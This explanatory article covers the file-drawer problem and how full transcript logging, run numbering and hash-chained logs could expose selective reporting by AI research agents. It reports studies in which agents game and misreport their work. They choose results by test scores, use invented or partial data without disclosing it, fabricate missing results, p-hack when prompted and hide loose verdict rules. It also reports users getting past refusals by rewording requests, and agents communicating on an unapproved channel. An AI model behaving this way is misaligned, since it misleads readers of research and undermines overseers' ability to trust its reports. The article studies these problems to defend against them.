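# Full transcript logging as a remedy for the file-drawer problem in AI-run research

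## The file-drawer problem and the case for recording everything

The file-drawer problem is the distortion of a scientific literature that occurs when researchers report only the studies and analyses that came out well. A reader who sees only the successes overrates the evidence and cannot tell by how much. Full transcript logging is a proposed remedy for research done by AI agents. An agent works by sending commands to a computer, so software can save every command, result and abandoned analysis. Readers can later compare the published report with this record, which is far more complete than any that human laboratories have kept.

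The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value, the probability of data at least that extreme if there were no effect, falls below 0.05, so about 5% of studies of nonexistent effects come out significant anyway. In the extreme case Rosenthal described, a whole field studies effects that do not exist, and its journals print only significant results. The journals then contain the 5% of studies that are false positives, while the other 95% stay in file drawers because they produced null results, which give no good evidence for the effect the researchers looked for. Every published finding is false, though nobody made an arithmetical mistake or invented any data. Rosenthal did not claim that any real field looked like this, but nobody could say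 how far a real field was from it, because nobody knew how many studies had gone unreported.

### What a drawer can hold

The most familiar form of the file-drawer problem is a whole study that nobody wrote up. Researchers can seldom count these studies, and one of the few good counts exists because a funder kept a list. Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) is an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced what became of 221 TESS studies from 2002 to 2012. About 60% of the studies with strong results had been published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Most of the loss came before submission, because the researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results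 made no significant difference to publication. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, repeated the analysis on later TESS projects and found the same pattern, though substantially weaker.

The file drawer can also hold unreported analyses from a published study. A researcher with one dataset may try several exclusion rules, control variables and statistical models, and report only the version that reaches significance. This is called p-hacking. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist and reports the best result. Each test has a 95% chance of coming out non-significant, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The researcher therefore has about a 64% chance of reporting a false positive with a p-value below 0.05. Analyses of a single dataset usually overlap, which lowers this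 figure, but it stays above the 5% that a reader would assume unless the analyses are nearly identical.

Finally, a study may measure several outcomes and report only some of them. A painkiller trial might record pain, mobility, sleep and mood, and the paper might mention only sleep. This resembles p-hacking and often accompanies it, but it leaves different evidence. Anyone with the original data file can find the column for mood even if nobody ran a test on it, whereas an abandoned regression disappears unless somebody saved the command.

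One cannot distinguish between these omissions using the published literature alone. For *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to code about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics had abstracts that reported only null findings. Their model of publication implies that significant results are roughly ten to a hundred times more likely to be published than null results. But they say their data cannot show whether researchers shelved a study, researchers repackaged it, or editors rejected it.

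Two related practices, p-hacking and HARKing, can distort results even when every study is published. HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, means finding a pattern and then writing the paper as though it had been predicted. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) distinguishes HARKing, which concerns what the analyst claimed, from p-hacking, which concerns what the analyst ran.

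The other is the problem of forking paths. Gelman and Loken (2013) described it in *The garden of forking paths* because they thought talk of "fishing" had misled people. They imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the problems concern health care, and Republicans when they concern the military. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would one found only among women, since women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, sees the pattern among men, runs one test and reports it.

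In Gelman and Loken's notation, *y* is the data and φ stands for all the choices that go into an analysis. A researcher who fixes φ beforehand computes T(y; φ), and the p-value is valid. A researcher who fishes computes many versions and reports the best. The researcher in the example computes only one, but it is T(y; φ(y)), because the choices depend on the data. With different data, the same person would have run and reported a different, equally reasonable test. The p-value is therefore too optimistic even though no analyses went unreported.

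This limits what logging can do. Even a complete record does not include the analyses that would have been run if the data had come out differently. At most, it can show the order of events, for instance that someone tabulated the results by sex before deciding to test men separately.

### Guessing at the drawer

If nobody can open the drawer, one can still ask how full it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rosenthal turned that question into a calculation, and its answer is now known as the fail-safe number. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, give the derivation. Express each study's result as a Z score, the number of standard errors between the estimate and no effect. If there is no effect, the sum of *k* independent Z scores has a standard deviation of √k, so dividing the sum by √k gives a combined Z for the whole set. Now add N hidden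 studies whose Z scores average zero. The sum does not change, but the divisor grows to √(k + N), and the combined Z shrinks. Set it equal to 1.645, the one-tailed threshold for p = 0.05, and solve for N. Since 1.645 squared is 2.706, the result is

N = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k

If ten published studies each have Z = 2, the sum is 20 and its square is 400. Dividing by 2.706 gives about 148, and subtracting the ten published studies leaves 138. This is the fail-safe number, or roughly how many hidden null studies it would take to bring the combined result down to the edge of significance. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to matter when the fail-safe number exceeded 5k + 10, which is 60 for these ten studies, well below 138.

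The problem is the assumption that the hidden studies average zero. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, pointed out that a file drawer is a biased sample by definition. If every study with a Z above 1.645 gets published, the remaining studies have lost their upper tail, and their average Z when there is no effect is about −0.11. This small bias adds up because it applies to every hidden study. Fragkos and colleagues reproduce a formula by Iyengar and Greenhouse that corrects for it. With that formula, the ten studies in the example can withstand only about 59 hidden ones, just short of Rosenthal's threshold. Scargle also imagined a drawer of mirror images, in which each hidden study is as negative as a published one is positive. If the hidden studies have a Z of −2, the example can withstand only seven.

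All three calculations use the same ten published studies. They differ only in the guess about the unpublished studies, which changes the answer from 138 to 7.

Scargle illustrated the problem with 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist, of which only the 50 significant ones were published. Combined, those 50 give a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁸. By the fail-safe method, it would take about 78 unpublished studies for each published one to account for this result without a real effect, but in this example 19 for each were enough. He concluded that one can trust a combination of studies only when certain that it includes every study carried out, and that a literature search can almost never provide that certainty.

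A log would have to list every study started and every analysis within each, so that a reader could count them instead of guessing how many there were.

### What an agent can leave on record

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans a study, writes the code, runs it and writes up the results with little human help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and found that both report selectively, favouring experiments that did well on the test data.

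The model in such a system only produces text. A harness is the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. A run is one execution of the agent on a task, from start to stop, and may contain many experiments. A transcript is the complete record of one run: the prompts, the model's text, the commands, code, outputs and files. Others in the field use slightly different definitions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to testing such systems, lists "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for a transcript and calls a single attempt at a task a trial. A log is all of a project's transcripts plus a list of every run anyone started.

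Here is an invented excerpt from a transcript, much shortened. Someone has asked the agent whether a tutoring app improves pupils' test scores.

| Step | What the agent does | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the data | 240 pupils, half with the app |
| 2 | Compares average scores | App group 1.1 points higher, p = 0.38 |
| 3 | Repeats step 2, adjusting for last year's score | 1.3 points higher, p = 0.21 |
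| 4 | Compares pass rates instead of scores | 61% against 57%, p = 0.53 |
| 5 | Repeats step 3 without pupils who attended less than 80% of lessons | 171 pupils left; 2.5 points higher, p = 0.04 |
| 6 | Writes the report | "Among regular attenders, the app raised scores by 2.5 points (p = 0.04)." |

The sentence in the report is accurate as far as it goes, and someone who reads only the report has no reason to doubt it. The transcript shows that it describes the last of four analyses, that two earlier comparisons of scores came out null, and that the agent looked at pass rates and then dropped them. The transcript therefore reveals unreported analyses and outcomes, but not whole studies that went unreported. If this was the ninth run on the same question and somebody had deleted the other eight, the excerpt would look the same. Only the list of runs guards against that, which is why it is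 part of the log.

Agents make such a record more necessary as well as easier to keep. In studies on people, recruitment and payment limit how many variations a researcher can run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) considers experiments in which language models replace human subjects, where another variation takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether models' answers drift towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand, and ran 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other, so a researcher could have picked almost any conclusion. She proposes preregistration, a public commitment to the hypotheses and methods before the data come in. A research agent that can rerun its own analyses just as quickly and cheaply has the same opportunity to pick its conclusion.

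Ashton observes that when an analyst asks a chatbot for one statistical model after another, the work leaves no audit trail unless the analyst deliberately builds one. The easier it is to try another specification, the more results there are to hide, and by default nobody records them. A harness can save everything, but somebody has to set it up to do so.

### Five conditions

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-run research alongside the paper. The argument for this is attractive, but a log reduces selective reporting only if all of the following hold.

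1. The record is complete. It covers every run, including the ones that crashed or that somebody stopped early, and every command within each run. It also needs the files and not just the agent's account of them. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that announces it has booked a flight, when the thing to check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

2. A reader can trace the published claim to the record. For the tutoring app, that means getting from "p = 0.04" to step 5, and to the exact code and data behind it. Without such a link an author could publish a spotless log of some other run.

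3. Someone reads it. TESS kept an online archive of its studies, yet the drawer stayed uncounted until Franco and colleagues searched for every manuscript and wrote to the authors of more than 100 studies that had left no trace.

4. The reader can understand it. Dropping the pupils who rarely attended may have been sensible, since they would hardly have used the app. It may also have been a hunt for a smaller p-value. The commands are identical in both cases, and a real transcript may bury them among thousands of others.

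5. What the reader finds has consequences. Somebody must correct the p-value, reject the paper, or get the null result to the people who combine studies.

TESS had a full list of its studies, which most fields lack, yet null results still went unpublished. Of 26 researchers who explained to Franco and colleagues why they had not written up a null result, 15 said they thought it had no chance of publication. The list allowed others to count the missing studies afterwards but gave the researchers no reason to publish them. Scargle counts fourteen steps between carrying out a study and its use in a combined analysis, and selection can occur at any of them. A transcript covers the first four at most, up to the writing of the paper. The rest depend on authors, referees, editors and whoever searches the literature.

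All five conditions must hold, so moderate confidence in each means low confidence that the whole set will. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The 80% is made up, and the conditions are surely not independent, since a journal that punishes omissions will probably also find people to read the logs. A log that nobody reads leaves the literature roughly as it was, but an incomplete log that passes for a complete one could be worse than no log. If forty analyses were run and the log shows four, a reader will correct for four and trust the corrected result more than it deserves.

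## Finding out what AI agents leave out of their reports

Franco and colleagues had to write to researchers to trace the missing TESS experiments. With an agent, an investigator can provide the same data and instructions again and observe the result. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) distinguishes agents from human researchers by the fact that anyone can replay an agent's selection. The paper models an agent as a random process that takes in a prompt and a dataset and outputs a choice of analysis. Running the agent a few hundred times shows how often it makes each choice. If an experimenter changes one thing between two batches of runs, any difference beyond chance comes from that change. This works only if the model, tools and settings stay the same and no human intervenes partway through.

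Luo and colleagues used the method in 2025 by changing the results the agent's selection step could see. Most later experiments changed the instructions.

### Turning the test scores upside down

A machine-learning study normally splits its data into three parts. The model learns from the training set, and the researcher compares versions of the model on the validation set. The test set stays untouched until the end, when it gives an unbiased estimate of how well the final version will do on new data. Trying ten versions on the test set and reporting only the best one is much like p-hacking, because part of the best score is luck.

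Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both produce several candidate studies and use an automatic scoring step to choose which to keep. Agent Laboratory scores each candidate between 0 and 1 and keeps the highest, while The AI Scientist v2 compares the whole set and picks one. In both systems, the scoring step receives the test results along with the plan and the code. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether those results drove the choice.

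They had both systems work out the hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into two classes, an invented task that could not have been in any model's training data. From the logs of each project they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then copied the five and reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored test results would choose the same way from both sets. With 20 projects and ten repeats of each, each system made 200 choices per condition.

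| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

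The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom candidate when the scores were genuine, but chose it in 49% of trials when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%, and it still picked the top candidate most often.

The reversal makes this convincing. In an ordinary project, the candidate that does best in validation usually does best on the test set too, so nobody can tell which score led to its selection. But reversed scores are also unnatural. A careful human who saw a model do well in training and validation and then fail on the test set would suspect a bug and might avoid the model as well. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much choosing by test score inflates the results of a normal project, where the scores mostly agree.

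Both systems date from 2025, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current agents. The mechanism is more likely to have persisted, because any harness that shows test results to whatever picks the winner invites the same bias. The obvious fix is to withhold the test scores until the system has chosen.

### Data that the papers did not mention

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Luo and colleagues looked for agents that train on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels without telling the systems, so even a system that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70% on the test set. A score well above that would show that something was wrong. They ran each system 20 times.

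Neither system had trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97% in another. In those four runs and one more, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. In one of those runs, the agent invented the data and reported 66% accuracy, which was below the 70% ceiling and so would not have raised suspicion. According to the log, the agent did this to speed up training or prototyping.

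These papers left out a step in the method that changes what the reported number means, which misleads readers even if no failed experiment was hidden. The investigators found the missing step by reading the code, and a list of runs would not have exposed it.

They attribute the behaviour of The AI Scientist v2 to internal feedback that favours quick solutions with high scores, but they did not test this interpretation by changing the feedback.

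Their paper also contains good evidence that agents do not cherry-pick at every opportunity. In one experiment the systems could use two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The investigators corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out worse. Agent Laboratory's choice of measure followed the order in the prompt rather than which score was better. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it had the worse score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which had the better score, but three runs are too few to support a conclusion. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures, but in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition,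 it reported neither and substituted others, such as its training loss.

The results on dataset choice were similarly mixed. Agent Laboratory was offered 20 datasets and asked to pick four. In 82% of the runs in which it made a selection, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 tended to pick easy datasets, but only when the prompt included the best previous score for each. With those scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18% without them.

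Much of this looks like carelessness, though a careless omission can mislead a reader as badly as a deliberate one. Anyone fixing the system still needs to know the cause, because reordering a list or tightening an instruction may prevent careless omissions but will do little about a scoring step that rewards good-looking results.

### Asking for a particular answer

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) kept the data and the question fixed and varied the prompt. Their agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate for each hypothesis, so the agents could not disagree merely because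 they measured different things.

The prompt came in five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. A fourth told the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, within conventional practice, and the most extreme openly encouraged exploration in the style of p-hacking. Across 4,946 runs with four language models, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the most extreme prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for programming. Because the baseline is a discouraging prompt, these gaps overstate what bias adds to a neutral request.

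The agent's conclusions shifted substantially when the prompt asked it to search for support for the hypothesis, but only modestly when the prompt just called the hypothesis plausible or implausible.

Another language model checked every run for validity. It rejected 23% of the runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of those with the most extreme one, for faults such as invented output or an estimate of the wrong quantity. The rates differed widely between models, rising from 5% to 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 29% to 84% for Qwen3 Coder. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it, so some agents reached the requested conclusion by methods that the checker accepted.

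Agents also disagreed when given the same prompt. On television news, the estimates in accepted runs ranged from negative to positive. Human teams disagree too. When 29 teams analysed the referee data in an earlier study, 20 found significant bias and nine did not. With agents, this disagreement makes selective reporting easy, because someone can run the same neutral prompt several times and publish only the run whose answer they like best.

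### The same estimates with a different verdict

AI agents can also leave something out when they move from numbers to a conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the design of an analysis (the choice of variables, sample and statistical model) from its verdict, which states whether the resulting estimates support the hypothesis.

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, each tested 20 times from scratch whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18, while a sample of 20 human teams had averaged 16. In all three groups, the most common result was an estimate whose 95% confidence interval included zero. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code judged the hypothesis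 supported in 10% of its runs.

Anyone with 53 estimates needs a rule for turning them into a verdict, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if four out of six estimates are negative and significant. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, while the distribution of its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left its rule out rather than loosened it. The prompt did not flip Codex's verdicts in this way, although a smaller share of Codex's estimates were positive and significant, a result that would count against the hypothesis.

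Every number in such a report would match the log. The warning signs are an instruction in the prompt, a missing rule, and a confident verdict based on mostly null estimates. This is a strong reason to keep the prompt in the record, and Bertran and colleagues argue that authors should disclose prompts in the same way as code and data.

The two experiments may have detected the same behaviour at different points, even though their results differ. In the referee and programming data, the prompts that asked for support also produced smaller p-values, whereas Claude Code's estimates on immigration did not change. Bertran and colleagues recorded one main p-value per run, so an agent that tried several statistical models and reported the best would show up as a smaller p-value. Alizadeh and colleagues counted all the models that each agent ran, so the same behaviour would show up only in the verdict.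 This is a guess, because the AI models and prompts also differed.

Pressure to produce a result can also make an agent hide that it has none. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce published results. The files supplied were not enough to reproduce some of them. Both agents recognised this at first, but when the prompt pushed for a particular result, they fabricated plausible output, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper when they should have marked the results as missing.

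### Refusals, and how people get round them

For *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions with coding agents. The agents refused when asked plainly to p-hack, but a prompt that presented a search through many models as sound practice could get past the refusal. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* gives the example of a user who asks for "alternative defensible approaches" and then for whichever comes closest to the original result. Researchers routinely ask for alternative approaches for good reasons, so a filter that looks for bad intentions in the wording will have trouble with such a request.

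A test of outright fraud gave a comparable result. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes an exercise with requests ranging from naive curiosity to deliberate sabotage of a competitor. GPT-5 refused or redirected all the fraudulent requests when the tester asked once, but not all of them in back-and-forth conversations. Most experiments on selective reporting give the agent a single prompt and let it work alone, so they may miss what happens when a disappointed user keeps asking.

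Some evidence of this comes from ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that staff at Meta use for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as by removing data from unfavourable days. Some users asked for it. One asked whether the new version's results were significant in any seven-day period. Another said that the experiment could reach significance without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to remove it. Such requests occasionally worked.

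A four-week test contains 22 seven-day periods, including four that don't overlap with each other. If each of those four has a 5% chance of a false positive, a change with no effect has a 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%, chance of looking significant in at least one. Searching all 22 raises the chance further.

To guard against errors, Meta had the language model choose which procedures to run but used fixed code to calculate every number in the tables and figures. This prevents invented numbers but not selective reporting, because the p-value for a hand-picked week can be correct. Meta also uses a report template that produces a document only once every required section has content and every table traces back to a calculation. The template makes it harder to drop a section unnoticed, but readers will not learn which periods the user tried and rejected unless a section must list them.

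Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, and for exclusions that users added or experiments that they extended after seeing results. Their report shows that p-hacking happens in real use, but they do not give the number of sessions that contained it. A person chose the questions in these sessions, so the p-hacking was partly the ordinary human kind, done with a very fast assistant. *Inference after coding agents* excludes this mixture from its model.

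### Why agents select, compared with why people do

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) points out that research on p-hacking and publication bias mostly assumes that researchers in leading journals can find the truth and that pressure leads them away from it. With agents, one has to consider both incompetence and the effect of pressure. The rejection rates in *Many AI Analysts* roughly indicate how much each contributes. About 23% of runs failed the check when nobody pushed for an answer, which suggests plain incompetence, and the most extreme prompt added another 34 percentage points.

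The best-documented reason people leave null results unreported is that they expect nobody to publish them, which many TESS researchers mentioned. Fatigue and embarrassment probably contribute, because a null result takes as long to write up as a positive one and may mean telling a funder that a favourite idea did not work. An agent has no career to protect and does not get bored with a dull manuscript. In the immigration experiment, it did not remember its previous runs. The largest loss Franco and colleagues found, the studies that nobody wrote up, might therefore disappear when agents do the writing.

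This is conjecture. The experiments on agents described here generally asked for a result or a report, so they could not measure how often an agent would abandon a study if left to itself. The person who started the run also still has career reasons to prefer good results. If that person deletes the disappointing reports, those results go unreported even though the agent was willing to write them up.

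Attachment to a belief is another supposed human cause, and Alizadeh and colleagues tested it in agents by telling them to take the role of a researcher opposed to immigration. The agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not change. Among the human teams, a later reanalysis linked researchers' views on immigration to the models they chose and the conclusions they reported, but Bertran and colleagues cite the original study of the same teams as evidence that prior beliefs had no strong association with results. Both experiments on agents suggest that they respond much more to an instruction to find support than to an opinion about what is true.

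The pressure that clearly grows with AI agents is the ease of running more analyses, because an agent can add a comparison in seconds. Claude Code's own plans for the immigration study implied about 20 estimates per run, and it produced 2.6 times as many. The human teams' plans implied about ten, and they produced 1.8 times as many. Agents can also repeat whole studies quickly. If an agent supports a hypothesis in 10% of neutral runs, as Claude Code did, someone who restarts it after each unsupportive verdict will need ten runs on average to get a supportive one. Recruiting ten more human teams would take months.

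Selection for whatever evaluators like can also act on an agent, both in the harness and in the training of the language model. In the harness, the reversed test scores give direct experimental evidence that the scoring step favored results that looked good, much as a journal might. In training, developers rely partly on ratings of the model's answers, and if the raters prefer a clear positive finding to an honest report of unclear results, the model may learn to supply one. Daley and colleagues say that the p-hacking advice at Meta fits sycophancy, the known tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. This is plausible, but none of the experiments here compares the same model before and after training on ratings, or trains one with raters who reward a plainly reported null result.

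## Recording every run

A researcher who writes a script for each analysis usually leaves a record of every attempt, unless they deliberately delete a script. Ashton observed that AI-assisted analysis leaves no such record by default. In one of her composite examples, an analyst at a health insurer asks an assistant whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary scans. Over four versions of the analysis, the estimated reduction grows from 3%, which is not significant, to 9%, with a p-value of 0.01. The analyst, who sincerely regards each change as an improvement, reports the last figure, and the assistant never mentions that it came from the fourth attempt.

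A saved chat history helps a little, but the user can delete it, and it may not contain the code that produced the reported number. Anyone who wants to count the unreported work later has to start recording before the first run and keep the record out of the control of anyone who might later want to remove parts of it.

### Capture by the harness

The easiest log to set up is a notebook that the agent keeps itself, but it is unreliable even when the agent isn't concealing anything. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent choose its own research questions, write five papers and keep a timeline. In three of the five runs, after software had condensed the agent's conversation, the agent treated an old message as new and gave itself up to 260 seconds of extra time. Fujimura therefore took all the times from the records of a second agent, which managed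 the sessions.

The harness is a better place to record, because every command passes through it. It can write one entry before it forwards a command and another when the result comes back, so a crash in between still leaves a trace. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that also advises creating each record when the event happens rather than reconstructing it after the work is finished. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder they built, which intercepts each action and saves what the model proposed, what actually ran, what changed as a result and which software versions were loaded. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so overhead is a weak reason not to record. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy, whereas a full transcript includes whatever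 text the model produced.

A single command can contain many analyses. Suppose the agent writes a script that fits 200 statistical models and prints only the smallest p-value. The harness records one command and one number. It therefore also has to save every file the script produced and a copy of the script as it stood when it ran, since the agent may overwrite it later. A reader can then find the loop in the script and see that it fit 200 models.

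*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained nearly identical models many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the investigator removed the selection that the task did not allow.

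Runs are easiest to record when the agent has few possible actions. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gave agents a simulated greenhouse and only five actions, such as starting a crop or reading a sensor. Its software stores every message with a fingerprint of its contents. When Ding and Feng replayed 12 of the recorded campaigns on another computer, the results matched bit for bit. An agent with a command line and internet access can act in far more ways, and the harness may not record all of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents at OpenAI had communicated through a shared message board that nobody had approved. A log designed around expected channels can miss one like it.

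### A number before the run starts

Each run should get its number before it starts. If runs get numbers only when they finish, those that crash or that somebody abandons never get one, and the archive lists runs 1 to 12 whether the team started 12 or 40. A small service that neither the agent nor the team can edit should issue the next number and record the time, the person, the question, the model version and the prompt. Only then should it release the key that the harness needs to call the model. If run 17 later has no transcript, anyone can see that it is missing.

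Some gaps in the run numbers will have harmless causes, such as a mistyped setting that stopped a run in its first second. Each run number therefore needs a final status with a reason. The status should also record whether anyone had seen results before the run ended. Otherwise, a run that someone stopped because it was going badly looks the same as one that ran out of credit.

Interruptions in agent runs are common enough to matter. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) accounts for 324 agent runs, 91 of which had a stage that stopped and restarted. Usage limits, ended sessions and crashes caused 59 of these interruptions. The researchers paused another 14 runs to spread out their usage, and the other 18 had causes such as a bug in a checking script or a request by the researchers. They kept the voided material from 35 runs separate instead of deleting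 it, and they list one finished run that was restarted by mistake. They also counted the 199 notes they had added to the logs. If they had left out the restarted runs, more than a quarter of the total would be missing, and nobody could check whether those runs had anything in common.

Fujimura's rule for the evaluation was to report every run whose start message had gone out and to exclude or repeat none after seeing its result. Runs 001 to 013 were for development, 014 was a pilot, and 015 to 019 were planned for the evaluation. After seeing the results of 015 to 017, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as one of the five evaluation runs and never started 019. The paper discloses this as a deviation. Even without the disclosure, a reader who knew the plan and found a paper on runs 014 to 018 would have had reason to ask about 019.

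The same paper mentions six short trials that ended once the agent had written its candidate questions, and Fujimura did not count them as runs. That may be reasonable for trials of a procedure, but a log meant to count everything should number them too. It makes sense to count a run as soon as the start message is sent, because nobody can know at that point how it will turn out.

Reruns need to be recorded with the same care. Partway through their study, Ding and Feng found an error in the data that their software supplied to some of the methods. They wrote the corrected setup into a new dated record, then reran the affected campaigns, including all of those for their main baseline. The main text uses the corrected results, and an appendix gives the original ones.

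### Storage and chained hashes

The agent must not be able to change the log, which usually means keeping it on a separate machine or account that allows new entries but not edits. The people who run the project should not be able to edit the log either, because they have the most to gain from removing runs from it.

Chained hashes make tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from any piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good formula nobody knows a practical way to find other data that gives the same one. In a chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents together with the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

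| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 7 starts | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Compares all pupils, p = 0.38 | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Compares regular attenders, p = 0.04 | 7e09 | c5d2 |

Suppose someone changes 0.38 to 0.03 in entry 2. Its fingerprint changes to, say, 19bf, but entry 3 still contains 7e09, so the two no longer match. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a fingerprint that no longer exists. Swapping the two entries also breaks the chain. The log system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also gives every entry a sequence number, and its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. The system can erase old contents, which matters if they include pupils' records, and still verify the chain because it keeps the fingerprints.

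The chain does not reveal two kinds of tampering. Someone can delete entry 3, since no later entry refers to it. Someone with full control of the storage can also change entry 2 and recompute every fingerprint after it, which leaves the chain consistent but false. Depositing the latest fingerprint, here c5d2, with an outsider at regular intervals exposes both, because a doctored chain will not reproduce it. Entries written since the last deposit remain unprotected, so frequent deposits are better.

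The outsider could be a journal, an archive or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of the blockchain at $2.30 per 100,000 events, but they think it is worthwhile only when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. For internal audits, they think a hash chain and write-once storage are enough. In their tests, the full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms. The workloads were synthetic, but the result is roughly what one would expect from the mathematics.

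A hash chain cannot protect an entry that nobody wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log of this kind cannot establish it. Suppose two projects have identical logs, but one log is complete and the other leaves out an analysis that somebody ran. Any test that uses only the log, including a check of its signatures and hashes, must give the same result for both, so it cannot confirm that the log is complete.

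Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. Harness capture therefore guards against an agent's forgetfulness and selective note-taking, but offers little protection if the harness is faulty or its owner has altered it.

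### Checking the list against the bills

The log has to be checked for completeness against a record that somebody else keeps. When an agent calls a commercial model, the provider has a usage record, and rented computers produce bills. If the model runs on a university's own machines, the job scheduler records what ran and when.

Zhao recommends comparing the two records in both directions, as financial auditors do. Someone may have invented a logged run that has no matching usage, and usage that matches no logged run may mean that a run is missing from the log. If a log contains 12 runs that used 30 million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge), but the provider billed the account for 80 million, then 50 million tokens are unexplained. At 2.5 million tokens a run, that is about 20 missing runs.

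The bill shows that somebody used the model, but not what they used it for. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments, but the mail server recorded four. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the same account. Nobody can tell from these records which happened. A research team can avoid much of this ambiguity by opening an account only for the project and attaching the run number to every request. Even then, 20 missing runs are easier to detect from the totals than a single short one, which could be lost among failed requests and rounding.

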